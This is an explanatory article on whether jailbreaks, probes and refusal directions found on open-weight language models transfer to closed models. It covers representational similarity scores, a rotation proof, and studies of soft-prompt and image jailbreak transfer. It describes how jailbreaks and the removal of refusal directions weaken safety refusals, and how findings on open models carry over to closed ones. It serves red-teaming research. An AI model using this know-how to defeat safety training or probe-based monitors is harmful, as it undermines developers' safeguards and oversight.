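# Do red-teaming findings on open models carry over to closed models through shared representations?

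## What would have to carry over, and how similarity is measured

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately looking for ways to make it fail, for example by getting it to give dangerous help or to obey instructions a stranger planted in a web page. What a red-teamer can examine depends on how the developer released the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware, and read or change the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where outsiders send it inputs and get outputs back.

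Most widely used models are closed, so much of what researchers know about the internal causes of failure comes from other models. A finding on an open model (the source) is often used as evidence about a closed one (the target). The finding has transferred if it holds on the target without anyone redoing the work there. Researchers usually expect transfer because large models, trained on much the same text for much the same purposes, come to represent their inputs in similar ways. They can measure that similarity, but it is unclear whether the measurement predicts transfer, and the answer may depend on what they are trying to carry over.

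Some companies release both open and closed models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of their frontier models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba Cloud had published the weights of weaker models (gpt-oss, Gemma 3, Grok-1 and Qwen3), and the entry for Anthropic mentions no weights. An open model from the same developer may or may not be a better stand-in for a closed model than an unrelated open model would be.

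### Three kinds of finding

The simplest finding to carry over from an open model is an input that makes it fail. A jailbreak, for example, gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, meant to divert the agent from its user's task. Both are pieces of text, so their meaning stays the same when they are sent to another model.

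A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's internal activations, such as whether the request the model is processing is harmful. A linear probe consists of one weight per activation and a threshold. Developers can use probes as monitors, and researchers use them to argue that a model contains some piece of information at a given point in its processing.

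Directions are vectors that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations or removed from them. The most important one for safety is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compute it by running the model on 32 requests it should decline and 32 harmless ones, averaging each group's activations at a fixed position, and subtracting one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector pushes the model toward refusing, and removing it makes refusals rarer.

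Testing an input, a probe or a direction on a target model takes different levels of access, which match fairly well the levels that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) set out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Black-box access, which means sending queries and examining outputs, is enough to test an input. Testing a probe requires at least grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the internals, including activations. Testing a direction requires white-box access, because the evaluator has to change the model's internal states as well as see them. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and that a developer could offer some of the deeper kinds through a controlled interface while keeping the parameters on its servers.

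There are recent exceptions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organisations that will assess its models from within the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looks much more restrictive.

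Testing a borrowed probe or direction requires access to the target model's activations. Someone with that access could usually train a new probe there, so transfer saves them labelled data and some time. Outsiders without it can't run the borrowed probe, so for them the useful claim about a closed model is often the weaker one that the same sort of probe would work if the developer trained it. An attacker, however, can find a jailbreak on a downloaded model and send the same text to a closed model without access to its activations, which makes jailbreak transfer a security problem as well as a research question.

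### The inference, premise by premise

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) states an argument that many people leave implicit. If a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents its input, then another model that represents the same inputs similarly should share the flaw, and the jailbreak should work on both. The paper acknowledges that the premise is an assumption, because nobody knows the exact mechanism that jailbreaks exploit. The argument can be extended to probes and directions as follows.

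1. The source and the target represent inputs similarly.
2. The finding depends on what is similar between them.
3. Therefore the finding holds in the target.

Outside researchers can check premise 1 by measurement for a pair of open models, but not for a closed target, because the two standard scores (defined below) need activations from both models. For a closed target, they have to rely on a general expectation about large models instead.

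In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They expect the convergence to increase as models grow and are trained on more data and tasks.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) keeps only a local version of it, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues for agreement in relational structure rather than in exact distances. But even the original hypothesis, if fully true, would not show that refusal mechanisms match. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, bigger models are more likely to reach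 the best available solution, and deep networks tend to find simple fits. These are reasons for models to represent the world similarly. What a model should refuse is largely its developer's policy, and two developers could train quite different policies into models that represent the world the same way.

The case for inputs carrying over is weakest at premise 2. A jailbreak might work because of how the source model represents a request, but it might also work because of how that model splits text into tokens, or because of a gap specific to its safety training. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) holds that shared representational geometry mediates transfer and builds a defence on that idea, but it also cites evidence that token patterns in an attack string help predict whether the attack will transfer. A closed product may also have separate classifiers that screen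 inputs and outputs. These can stop an attack that would have worked on the model behind them, and comparing the two models' representations would not reveal this.

Premise 2 is less of a problem for a probe, which works only on the representation. The difficulty is with the word "similarly" in premise 1. A probe's weights are tied to particular coordinates of the source model's activations, so using it unchanged requires the property to lie along the same coordinates in the target. The common similarity scores do not test for that. The property might also account for only a small part of the activations, so two models could agree closely overall and still differ on the part the probe reads.

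Directions have the same problem with coordinates as probes, but premise 2 is harder to satisfy for directions. Adding a vector at one layer changes what the model does only because later layers respond to it, so two models could match at that layer and still use the vector differently afterwards.

Even a single model can have several distinct refusal directions. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven sets of requests, ranging from dangerous ones to ones with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean that they point the same way), and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Adding any of them still had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed more clearly when they were removed. Without the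 safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the model still refused requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities at rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. A refusal direction borrowed from another model could therefore seem to work fully when tested by adding it but only partly when tested by removing it. Adding a direction also requires choosing a layer and a strength, and these can differ between models. Joad and colleagues settled on layer 20 and a strength of 100 in Gemma, but layer 16 and a strength of 2.5 in Meta's Llama-3-8B.

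### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Measuring similarity requires choosing which numbers to compare. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the vector at each token position, computing something, and adding the result back in. The residual stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Activations are the values a model computes for a particular input, and the representation of that input is the vector of activations at a chosen layer.

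A similarity score depends on the layer, token and prompts used to compute it. Angell and colleagues take the last token of the prompt, four-fifths of the way through the model's layers, because similarity at that depth best predicted whether jailbreaks would transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues also take the last token, but halfway through the layers. Huh and colleagues, comparing language models with vision models, averaged over all the tokens after finding no strong agreement with the last one alone. Angell and colleagues compare models on 10,000 harmless prompts so that the score doesn't depend on refusal mechanisms that only sensitive content triggers, while Wertheizer and colleagues relate transfer to similarity on harmful prompts. Two models could plausibly represent recipes and homework questions similarly but requests for weapons differently, so a similarity score of 0.6 means little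 unless the reader knows which kinds of prompts were used.

Elhage and colleagues also observe that, setting aside some details of normalisation, one could rotate the residual stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The individual axes of the stream therefore have no fixed meaning, and there is no reason to expect the 57th coordinate of one model to correspond to the 57th coordinate of another. A sensible similarity score should be the same before and after such a rotation.

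### Two scores

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Their idea was to stop comparing coordinates and to compare relations between inputs. Run $n$ inputs through both models. Put the first model's activations in a matrix $X$ with one row per input, do the same with the second model's in $Y$, and subtract from each column its mean. Now let $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of inputs $i$ and $j$ in the first model, a measure of how alike that model makes them, and $L_{ij}$ is the same for the second. Linear CKA is

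$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, this is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of similarities, and it runs from 0 to 1. Both tables are $n$ by $n$ however wide the models are, which lets one compare a model with 2,000 dimensions to one with 8,000.

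The mutual nearest-neighbour score throws away more. For each input $i$, list its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other inputs, once in each model, and call the two lists $S_X(i)$ and $S_Y(i)$. The score that Huh and colleagues use is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$m(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

A score of 1 means that every input has the same $k$ neighbours in both models, and 0 means that no input shares any. Angell and colleagues use a variant that divides the number of neighbour links the models share by the number that appear in either model. If the first score is $m$, the variant equals $m/(2-m)$, so it ranks pairs of models in the same order but gives lower scores for partial overlap. For example, a score of one half becomes one third.

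We can calculate both scores by hand using four inputs and two tiny models with two activations each. Suppose the inputs are a harmful and a harmless request about medicine, and one of each about computing. Both models encode the subject in the first activation and harmfulness in the second, but they differ in how much weight they give each.

| Input | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, medicine | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |
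| Harmless, medicine | (3, −2) | (2, −3) |
| Harmful, computing | (−3, 2) | (−2, 3) |
| Harmless, computing | (−3, −2) | (−2, −3) |

Each column already averages zero, so there is nothing to subtract. For CKA, the dot products of the harmful medical request with all four inputs, in order, are 13, 5, −5, −13 in the first model and 13, −5, 5, −13 in the second. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives 169 − 25 − 25 + 169 = 288. The other three inputs give the same total, so the numerator is 4 × 288 = 1,152. The denominator is the product of the square roots of the two models' sums of squares. The squares in one list add up to 169 + 25 + 25 + 169 = 388, or 1,552 over all four inputs. Both models have this same sum, so the denominator is also 1,552. CKA is 1,152 / 1,552, about 0.74.

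With $k = 1$, the neighbour score compares each input's nearest neighbour in the two models. In the first model, the harmful medical request is at distance 4 from the harmless medical one, 6 from the harmful computing one and about 7.2 from the harmless computing one, so its nearest neighbour is the other medical request. In the second model, the first two distances are swapped, so its nearest neighbour is the other harmful request. The same change happens for the other three inputs, so the score is 0.

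CKA gives these eight points a score of 0.74, while the nearest-neighbour measure gives them 0. CKA is high because the large entries dominate it, and those entries (each input with itself, each input with its opposite) are identical in the models. The models differ only in the fives, which determine each input's nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues found something similar with real models. CKA showed only a very weak trend toward alignment, and they switched to nearest neighbours partly because they thought the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical.

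A weakness of the neighbour score is that it depends on the choice of $k$. Raising $k$ to 2 in the example changes the score from 0 to 1, because both models rank the opposite corner last and so share the same two nearest neighbours. With $k = 3$, any two models would score 1, because there are only three other inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the score generally approaches 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the whole set. Low scores are also hard to interpret. The highest agreement between language and vision models that Huh and colleagues show is 0.16, with $k = 10$ and 1,024 captioned images. Chance alone would give about 0.01 for any one pair of layers, so 0.16 is clearly above chance. They leave open whether it reflects strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

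### What the scores leave out

Rotating either model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes it, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same value for any representation with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, provided the inputs are linearly independent. Such a score would be useless for wide models and modest test sets.

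The neighbour score does not change under rotation or overall scaling either, and it depends on distances only through which items count as nearest neighbours. Multiplying the first model's subject coordinate by ten puts medicine and computing 60 apart instead of 6. With $k = 1$, the neighbour score between the old and new versions is still 1, while CKA falls to about 0.92.

A similarity score can reasonably ignore rotation, for the reason Elhage and colleagues give, but such a score can't reliably predict whether a probe will still work when moved to another model. In the first model, a simple probe for harm that flags a request if the second coordinate is positive gets all four inputs right. Rotating the model's activations by ninety degrees can put the subject on the second coordinate. CKA between the original and the rotated copy is 1, and so is the neighbour score, but the unchanged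 probe now flags both medical requests and neither computing one, so it gets only two of the four right. On the second model in the table, where the neighbour score was 0, the same probe gets all four right.

So a probe can be useless despite a perfect similarity score, or work perfectly despite a score of zero. If one model's activations are a rotated copy of another's, the mismatch is easy to correct with a Procrustes map, the rotation that best aligns two models' activations on the same inputs. A related test of whether two models are compatible is stitching, which feeds one model's activations through a small trained map into the other's later layers. Both methods require access to the target model's internals, which outsiders lack with a closed model.

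Both scores are also symmetric, meaning they stay the same if the two models are swapped, but transfer can depend on direction. An attack that beats a heavily guarded model will probably work on a lightly guarded one more often than the reverse, and a symmetric score can't reflect that difference. Angell and colleagues average the two directions of transfer before comparing the result with similarity. That makes the comparison fair, but a red-teamer who develops attacks on an open model to use against a closed one only cares about transfer in that direction.

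## Two networks that behave alike but represent inputs differently

In 2024, two research groups tried to transfer jailbreaks between vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Both groups optimised images that made one model comply with harmful requests, and both found that the images had almost no effect on other models. This was surprising because text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, and images altered to fool one image classifier have long fooled others.

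*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that whether an attack transfers depends on where it enters the network. An input attack changes what the model receives, such as the text of a prompt or the pixels shown to a classifier. A representation attack adds a vector to the activations the model computes from that input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that input attacks can transfer, but that representation attacks don't unless the two models' activations line up geometrically. Under this distinction, a jailbreak string is an input attack, while a refusal direction taken from another model works like a representation attack.

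### The proof

Take a network that computes a single number, such as a score that decides whether it complies. It first maps the input $x$ to a representation $\varphi(x)$, a vector of $H$ activations, and then takes a weighted sum with weights $w$:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\varphi(x).$$

Now choose any invertible $H\times H$ matrix $Q$ and build a second network with

$$\varphi'(x)=Q^{-1}\varphi(x),\qquad w'=Q^\top w.$$

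The new weights undo whatever $Q^{-1}$ did to the representation, so the two networks give the same output for every input. If an attacker changes the input by $\delta$, the second network's output is

$$w'\cdot\varphi'(x+\delta)=w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\varphi(x+\delta)=w\cdot\varphi(x+\delta),$$

which is the first network's output under the same attack. Input attacks therefore transfer perfectly, whatever $Q$ is. The result is close to trivial, since two functions that agree on every input also agree on the malicious ones.

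Suppose instead that the attacker adds a vector $d$ to the activations. The first network's output moves by $w^\top d$. In the second network,

$$w'\cdot(\varphi'(x)+d)=w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\varphi(x)+w^\top Q\,d=f(x)+w^\top Q\,d,$$

so the output moves by $w^\top Qd$. The two shifts are equal for every $d$ only if $w^\top Q=w^\top$, and an arbitrary invertible matrix will not usually satisfy that. (One particular $d$ can get by with less, since it only needs $w^\top Qd=w^\top d$.)

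### How much survives a random rotation

The condition for equal harm is strict, but an attacker might be content with half the effect. To see how much survives, Gupta and colleagues let $Q$ be a random rotation or reflection. An attacker who may add a vector of length $\varepsilon$ does most damage to the first network by pointing it along $w$, which moves the output by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. The same vector moves the second network's output by $\varepsilon\,w^\top Qw/\lVert w\rVert$. Dividing the second shift by the first gives the transfer ratio,

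$$R=\frac{w^\top Qw}{\lVert w\rVert^2}=\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$.

A random rotation sends $w$ to a random direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in $H$ dimensions. It is as likely to be negative as positive, so the borrowed vector pushes in the wrong direction half the time. The squares of all $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/H$, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $1/\sqrt H$. For large $H$, $R$ is approximately normal, and its average absolute value is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$.

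Several of the language models in the paper's experiments, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, have $H=4{,}096$. At that width the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the average of $|R|$ is about 0.012. The best possible attack on the source would keep roughly 1% of its strength on the target. Large exceptions are extremely rare, because

$$\Pr(|R|\ge t)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12(H-1)t^2\right),$$

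and putting in $t=0.1$ gives less than 3 in a billion. An attacker could try to compensate with a vector eighty times as long, but half the time that would only push harder in the wrong direction.

### Similarity scores and transfer come apart

If $Q$ is a rotation, CKA and the nearest-neighbour score are both exactly 1, while a raw direction typically keeps about 1% of its effect. Gupta and colleagues don't draw this conclusion about similarity scores, but it follows from their setup and the definition of CKA.

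If $Q$ is some other invertible map, CKA can fall below 1. The networks still compute the same function, so input attacks transfer perfectly.

The two small models in the earlier worked example can behave alike despite representing inputs differently. The second multiplies the first's subject coordinate by 2/3 and its harmfulness coordinate by 3/2. Suppose the first network outputs its harmfulness coordinate, so that $w=(0,1)$. The matching weights for the second are $w'=(0,2/3)$, and both networks then output 2 for each harmful request and −2 for each harmless one. Their CKA is 0.74 and their neighbour score with $k=1$ is 0, yet any input attack that works on one works on the other. Even a representation attack mostly carries over, since a vector that lowers the first output by 3 lowers the second by 2. The same vector has no effect on the copy rotated by ninety degrees, even though both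 scores for that copy are 1.

Someone with activations from both models could still undo the rotation with a Procrustes map, as researchers have tried to do with probes and refusal directions.

Elhage and colleagues observed that one can also make rotated copies of real language models, but they set aside the details of normalisation. *QuaRot* (2024), a later paper on running models at lower numerical precision, explains that a normalisation step called RMSNorm is compatible with rotation because it divides by the vector's length, which rotation preserves. Another kind, LayerNorm, also subtracts an average, which singles out one direction, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that engineers can first rewrite the model to use RMSNorm.

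This freedom to rotate also limits what outsiders can learn about a closed model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) proves that no number of queries can show which rotated version the developer is running, because every version gives the same outputs.

### Classifiers and soft prompts

For a first test on trained networks, Gupta and colleagues used ten image classifiers with the same architecture (ResNet18) and the same training images, differing only in random seed. Each was about 95% accurate. The researchers took 20 pictures from one class and used between one and seven source networks to optimise a single perturbation that would make a network assign all the pictures to another class. When they perturbed the pixels, the attack worked about as well on held-out networks as on the source networks, or slightly less well. When they perturbed the activations at an inner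 layer, the attack still worked on the source networks but was far less successful on the held-out ones. Larger perturbations and more source networks didn't improve transfer. Attacks at layer 1 sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks' representations have not diverged much that early.

For language models, the researchers used soft prompts. A model normally looks up a vector for each token it reads. A soft prompt supplies the vectors directly, and they need not match any word. The researchers optimised 80 such vectors on one model to make it answer harmful requests, then gave them to other models. This only works between models of equal width, so they used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families in three groups, with widths of 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120. They repeated each attack five times, and another language model graded the answers for harmful helpfulness.

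The soft prompts mostly did not increase harmful output on the other models in the group. Their success on the source model varied a lot between runs, which the researchers list as a limitation because a weak attack's failure on other models is poor evidence against transfer. But prompts that had worked well on the source model also failed on the others.

They then looked for a case where representation attacks should transfer. They fine-tuned one 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately on three datasets, saving it every 200 steps, up to 800. Including the starting model, this gave 13 closely related versions. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these versions, often with the same success as on the source version.

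To compare the representations, they ran 100 passages of web text through each model and computed CKA and a simpler score, the cosine similarity between two models' vectors for each passage, averaged over all passages. Unlike CKA, this cosine compares the models coordinate by coordinate, so rotating one model's vectors changes it.

| Pair of models | Average cosine | CKA | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
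| Fine-tuned versions of one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | consistently transfer |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 | almost never transfer |

Some independent pairs had nearly the same CKA as the fine-tuned pairs, even though soft prompts failed between almost all independent models. Cosine similarity completely separated the two groups. The rotation argument predicts this pattern, but the CKA scores may be inflated because the formula in the paper's appendix doesn't subtract each column's mean. Without that step, a large component common to all inputs can push the score toward 1.

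The comparison also includes no cosines between 0.05 and 0.9, so it can't show how much alignment is enough. The fine-tuned versions share nearly everything, including most of their behaviour, so it is hard to attribute the result to alignment alone. A cleaner test would rotate one version's activations without changing its answers, then check whether the soft prompts stopped working. Gupta and colleagues mention a similar idea, randomly permuting a model's weights, as a possible defence.

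### Why the image jailbreaks failed

Most of the vision-language models in these studies connect an image encoder to a language model through a small trained network called a projector. The projector turns the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside text. Gupta and colleagues argue that, for the language model, text is the input and an image is more like a disturbance of its activations.

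If so, text jailbreaks should transfer between these models even though images don't. The researchers tested 16 Prismatic models, optimising a text suffix against two at a time and trying it on the other 14, with no image present. Success on the held-out models ranged from 0 to 100%, even for a single suffix. It tended to be higher when the held-out model was built on the same language model as the two used for optimisation, but sharing an image encoder made little difference.

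In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used the same collection with some additions, for a total of more than 40 models. The images they optimised to jailbreak models always worked on the models they were made for, including groups of eight attacked at once. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model.

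Attack images transferred only between very similar models. When two models started from identical weights and one had extra training data, an image made for the first raised the second's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Images also transferred to later checkpoints of the same model, but less so as training continued. An image made after one pass through the data scored about 40% after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. Attacking eight very similar models together brought transfer close to the maximum for most targets.

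The exception was a model whose developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model. Images made by attacking otherwise identical models had no effect on it, even when the researchers attacked eight of them at once. This is some of the best evidence that the projector matters, because the models' starting weights were all the same.

Gupta and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare how models represented 100 small photographs. They found that no two models had similar vectors just after the projector, but by the last layer, models built on the same language model represented the photographs similarly again. An attack transferred when they optimised it on the vectors leaving the projector rather than on the image. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a revised version listed for a 2026 conference, they also report that aligning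 the models' representations restores transfer, both for image jailbreaks and for attacks on language models' activations.

However, an attack placed after the projector has to be inserted into the target as vectors and can't be uploaded as a picture. The operator of a closed model would not allow that insertion, so this result helps explain the failures but doesn't give outsiders a new way to attack closed models.

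Calling images representation attacks is also a problem, because $x$ in the theorem is whatever both networks receive, and two vision-language models can receive the same image. If they computed the same function of image and text, every image jailbreak would transfer between them, even if their projectors differed. The failures to transfer therefore show that the models respond differently to strange images. Mismatched projectors are a plausible cause, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

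Results from a different design are harder to explain by the projector. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, a family of models that have no projector of the usual kind and instead convert each image into discrete tokens, which they process together with the text tokens. An image optimised on the 7-billion-parameter version succeeded on up to 72.5% of new harmful requests there, but on none with the 30-billion-parameter version. On LLaVA, which has a projector, the image raised success by only 1.2 percentage points, from 8.8% to 10%, whereas a text suffix from the same source raised it by 32.5 points.

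The result on the larger Chameleon is weak evidence about images in particular, because that model refused 98.8% of the requests without any attack and even the best text suffix succeeded only 6.3% of the time. The researchers also optimised their images through a smooth approximation of the image tokeniser. In a separate test on the source model, using the real tokeniser cut the success rate of one of their two methods from 70% to 0% and the other from 71.3% to 47.5%. Some of the loss may therefore come from the tokeniser rather than the change of model. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this design, and suggest that Chameleon models also differ in how they represent images.

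Schaeffer and colleagues had instead proposed that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. A text suffix of 20 tokens allows around $10^{100}$ possibilities, while their images allowed around $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$, so the optimiser can easily find an image that exploits quirks of one model, or of eight at once, without finding a weakness that other models share. On this view, better-constrained images might transfer even if the projectors were unchanged.

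Differences between projectors may make it harder for image jailbreaks to transfer, but they do not rule it out. The later paper *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports image jailbreaks that transfer from a single open model. They raised average success from 6 to 52% on five other open models on one benchmark, and from 20 to 32% on three closed models. The paper attributes earlier failures to overfitting to the source model.

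### How much the theorem settles

Input attacks transfer perfectly in the theorem because the two networks compute exactly the same function. The 16 vision-language models clearly did not, or each text suffix would have worked equally well on all of them. So the theorem can't predict whether a given jailbreak will transfer between real models, which depends on how closely the models agree on that kind of input.

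Real models might still be close enough to the ideal case for its geometry to hold approximately. The geometry does hold when two models agree exactly. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves this for a broad class of models, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates it. The class includes language models that score each possible next token by a dot product between the final representation and a vector for that token. If two such models have the same width and assign identical probabilities on every input, an invertible linear map must connect their final representations, provided the vectors involved span the whole space. The second network in the proof by Gupta and colleagues is therefore less of a special case than it looks, at least at the last layer.

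Near agreement in outputs guarantees much less about representations. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have arbitrarily close output probabilities, averaged over the data, even when no linear map connects their representations. In their construction, the models arrange clusters of inputs in different orders, and each model's token vectors follow its own arrangement. As the token vectors get longer, both models become nearly certain of the same answers, so the gap in probabilities shrinks toward zero, but the representations don't change. The researchers also trained image classifiers that performed about equally well but had substantially different representations.

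If real models differ like this, a direction taken from one model is even harder to use in another than the rotation argument suggests, because there may be no rotation that maps one model's representations onto the other's. Input attacks are no longer guaranteed to transfer either. Two models can agree closely on average over ordinary text and still disagree on a rare, unusual string, and optimised jailbreaks are often strings of this kind.

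How close separately trained models come to being rotated copies of each other is partly an empirical question. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained two small GPT-2-style language models from scratch, each with six layers and a width of 512. They then looked for a rotation of the residual stream and a reordering of neurons and attention heads that would match one model to the other, and tested the match by blending the two sets of weights. If the models differed only in these ways, the blend should perform as well as the original models. Blending without any matching raised the loss (the prediction error that training minimises) by as much as 4.35, and the best matching cut this increase to 0.41. With small image models, the increase fell to zero.

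The angles of the rotation used to match the residual streams were spread almost evenly around the circle, so the researchers called the rotation largely arbitrary. This supports treating $Q$ as random for models trained separately. Fine-tuned versions of one model start with the same coordinates and move only slightly, which would explain why soft prompts carry over between them. But the remaining 0.41 means that rotation and reordering did not account for all the differences between even two small language models with the same design and training data.

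Gupta and colleagues suggest that a single representation attack might eventually work on many models if the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right that representations converge as models grow. The rotation argument is a reason to doubt this, because models could converge completely by Huh and colleagues' score and still represent the same input with different vectors.

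## Are language models converging? A 2026 retest

The argument for transfer to closed models relies on the expectation that large models converge. Gröger and colleagues retested that expectation and found that some of the evidence for it came from how researchers compute similarity. Common similarity scores rise as models get wider or deeper, even when their representations are unrelated. More capable models are usually wider and deeper, so similarity can appear to grow with capability even when the models aren't converging.

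### Similarity that comes from chance

A model's width, $d$, is the number of activations it has at a layer. To see how width affects CKA, suppose two models produce pure noise. For each of $n$ inputs, every activation in $X$ and $Y$ is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The models have nothing in common, so a useful score should be close to 0.

The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared entries of $Y^\top X$. This matrix has $d^2$ entries, and each is a sum of $n$ independent products with mean 0 and variance 1. Its square therefore averages $n$, and the numerator averages about $nd^2$. In the denominator, $X^\top X$ has $d$ diagonal entries close to $n$ and about $d^2$ others whose squares average $n$, so

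$$\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F^2\approx dn^2+d^2n=nd(n+d).$$

The same holds for $Y$, which gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

At a width of 4,096, two unrelated models score about 0.98 on 100 inputs and 0.29 on 10,000. The score is high on few inputs because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Each input's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with other inputs, so both models' tables of dot products have large values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere, and the diagonals match even when the models are unrelated.

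CKA also overstates the similarity of models that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove this for pairs of noisy models that share a signal. If $c$ is the CKA such a pair would get with unlimited inputs, the same arithmetic gives a score of about $(d+nc)/(d+n)$. A pair with a true CKA of 0.25 and a width of 4,096 would score 0.47 on 10,000 inputs. On 100 inputs it would score 0.98, the same to two decimal places as the unrelated pair.

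The nearest-neighbour score doesn't have this problem. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one model has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being on the other model's list. With $k=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the expected overlap is about 0.01, however wide the models are.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which usually makes chance CKA lower than the noise formula suggests. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) gives the exact average over random pairings of the $n$ inputs as $\sqrt{p_Xp_Y}/(n-1)$, where $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the two models' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions over which each model's activations spread. Two models with an effective dimension of 20 would have a chance CKA of about 0.2 on 100 inputs, even if each were 4,096 wide, so their published widths aren't enough to estimate it.

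Depth adds a further bias. Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. For two models with 32 layers each, that is the highest of 1,024 scores, and the highest of many chance scores is above a typical one. Gröger and colleagues show that this excess grows at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The growth is slow, but it adds to the bias from width.

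### Calibration by shuffling

Their correction estimates how high a score would be if the two models' representations were unrelated:

1. Run the same inputs through both models and compute the score as usual, including any search over layers.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, using the same shuffle at every layer, so that each input is compared with a random input's representation.
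3. Recompute the score, again including the search over layers, and repeat with at least 200 different shuffles.
4. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold, $\tau$.
5. Rescale the real score $s$ so that anything at or below the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

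Shuffling preserves each model's width, depth and geometry, and removes only the correspondence between inputs. In the noisy pair above, chance CKA on 100 inputs averages 0.976 and the raw score is 0.982. Using the chance average as the threshold would give (0.982 − 0.976) / (1 − 0.976) = 0.25, the true value. The actual method gives slightly less because its threshold is a little above the average. Shuffling should come before the search over layers, because calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best one inflates the result again.

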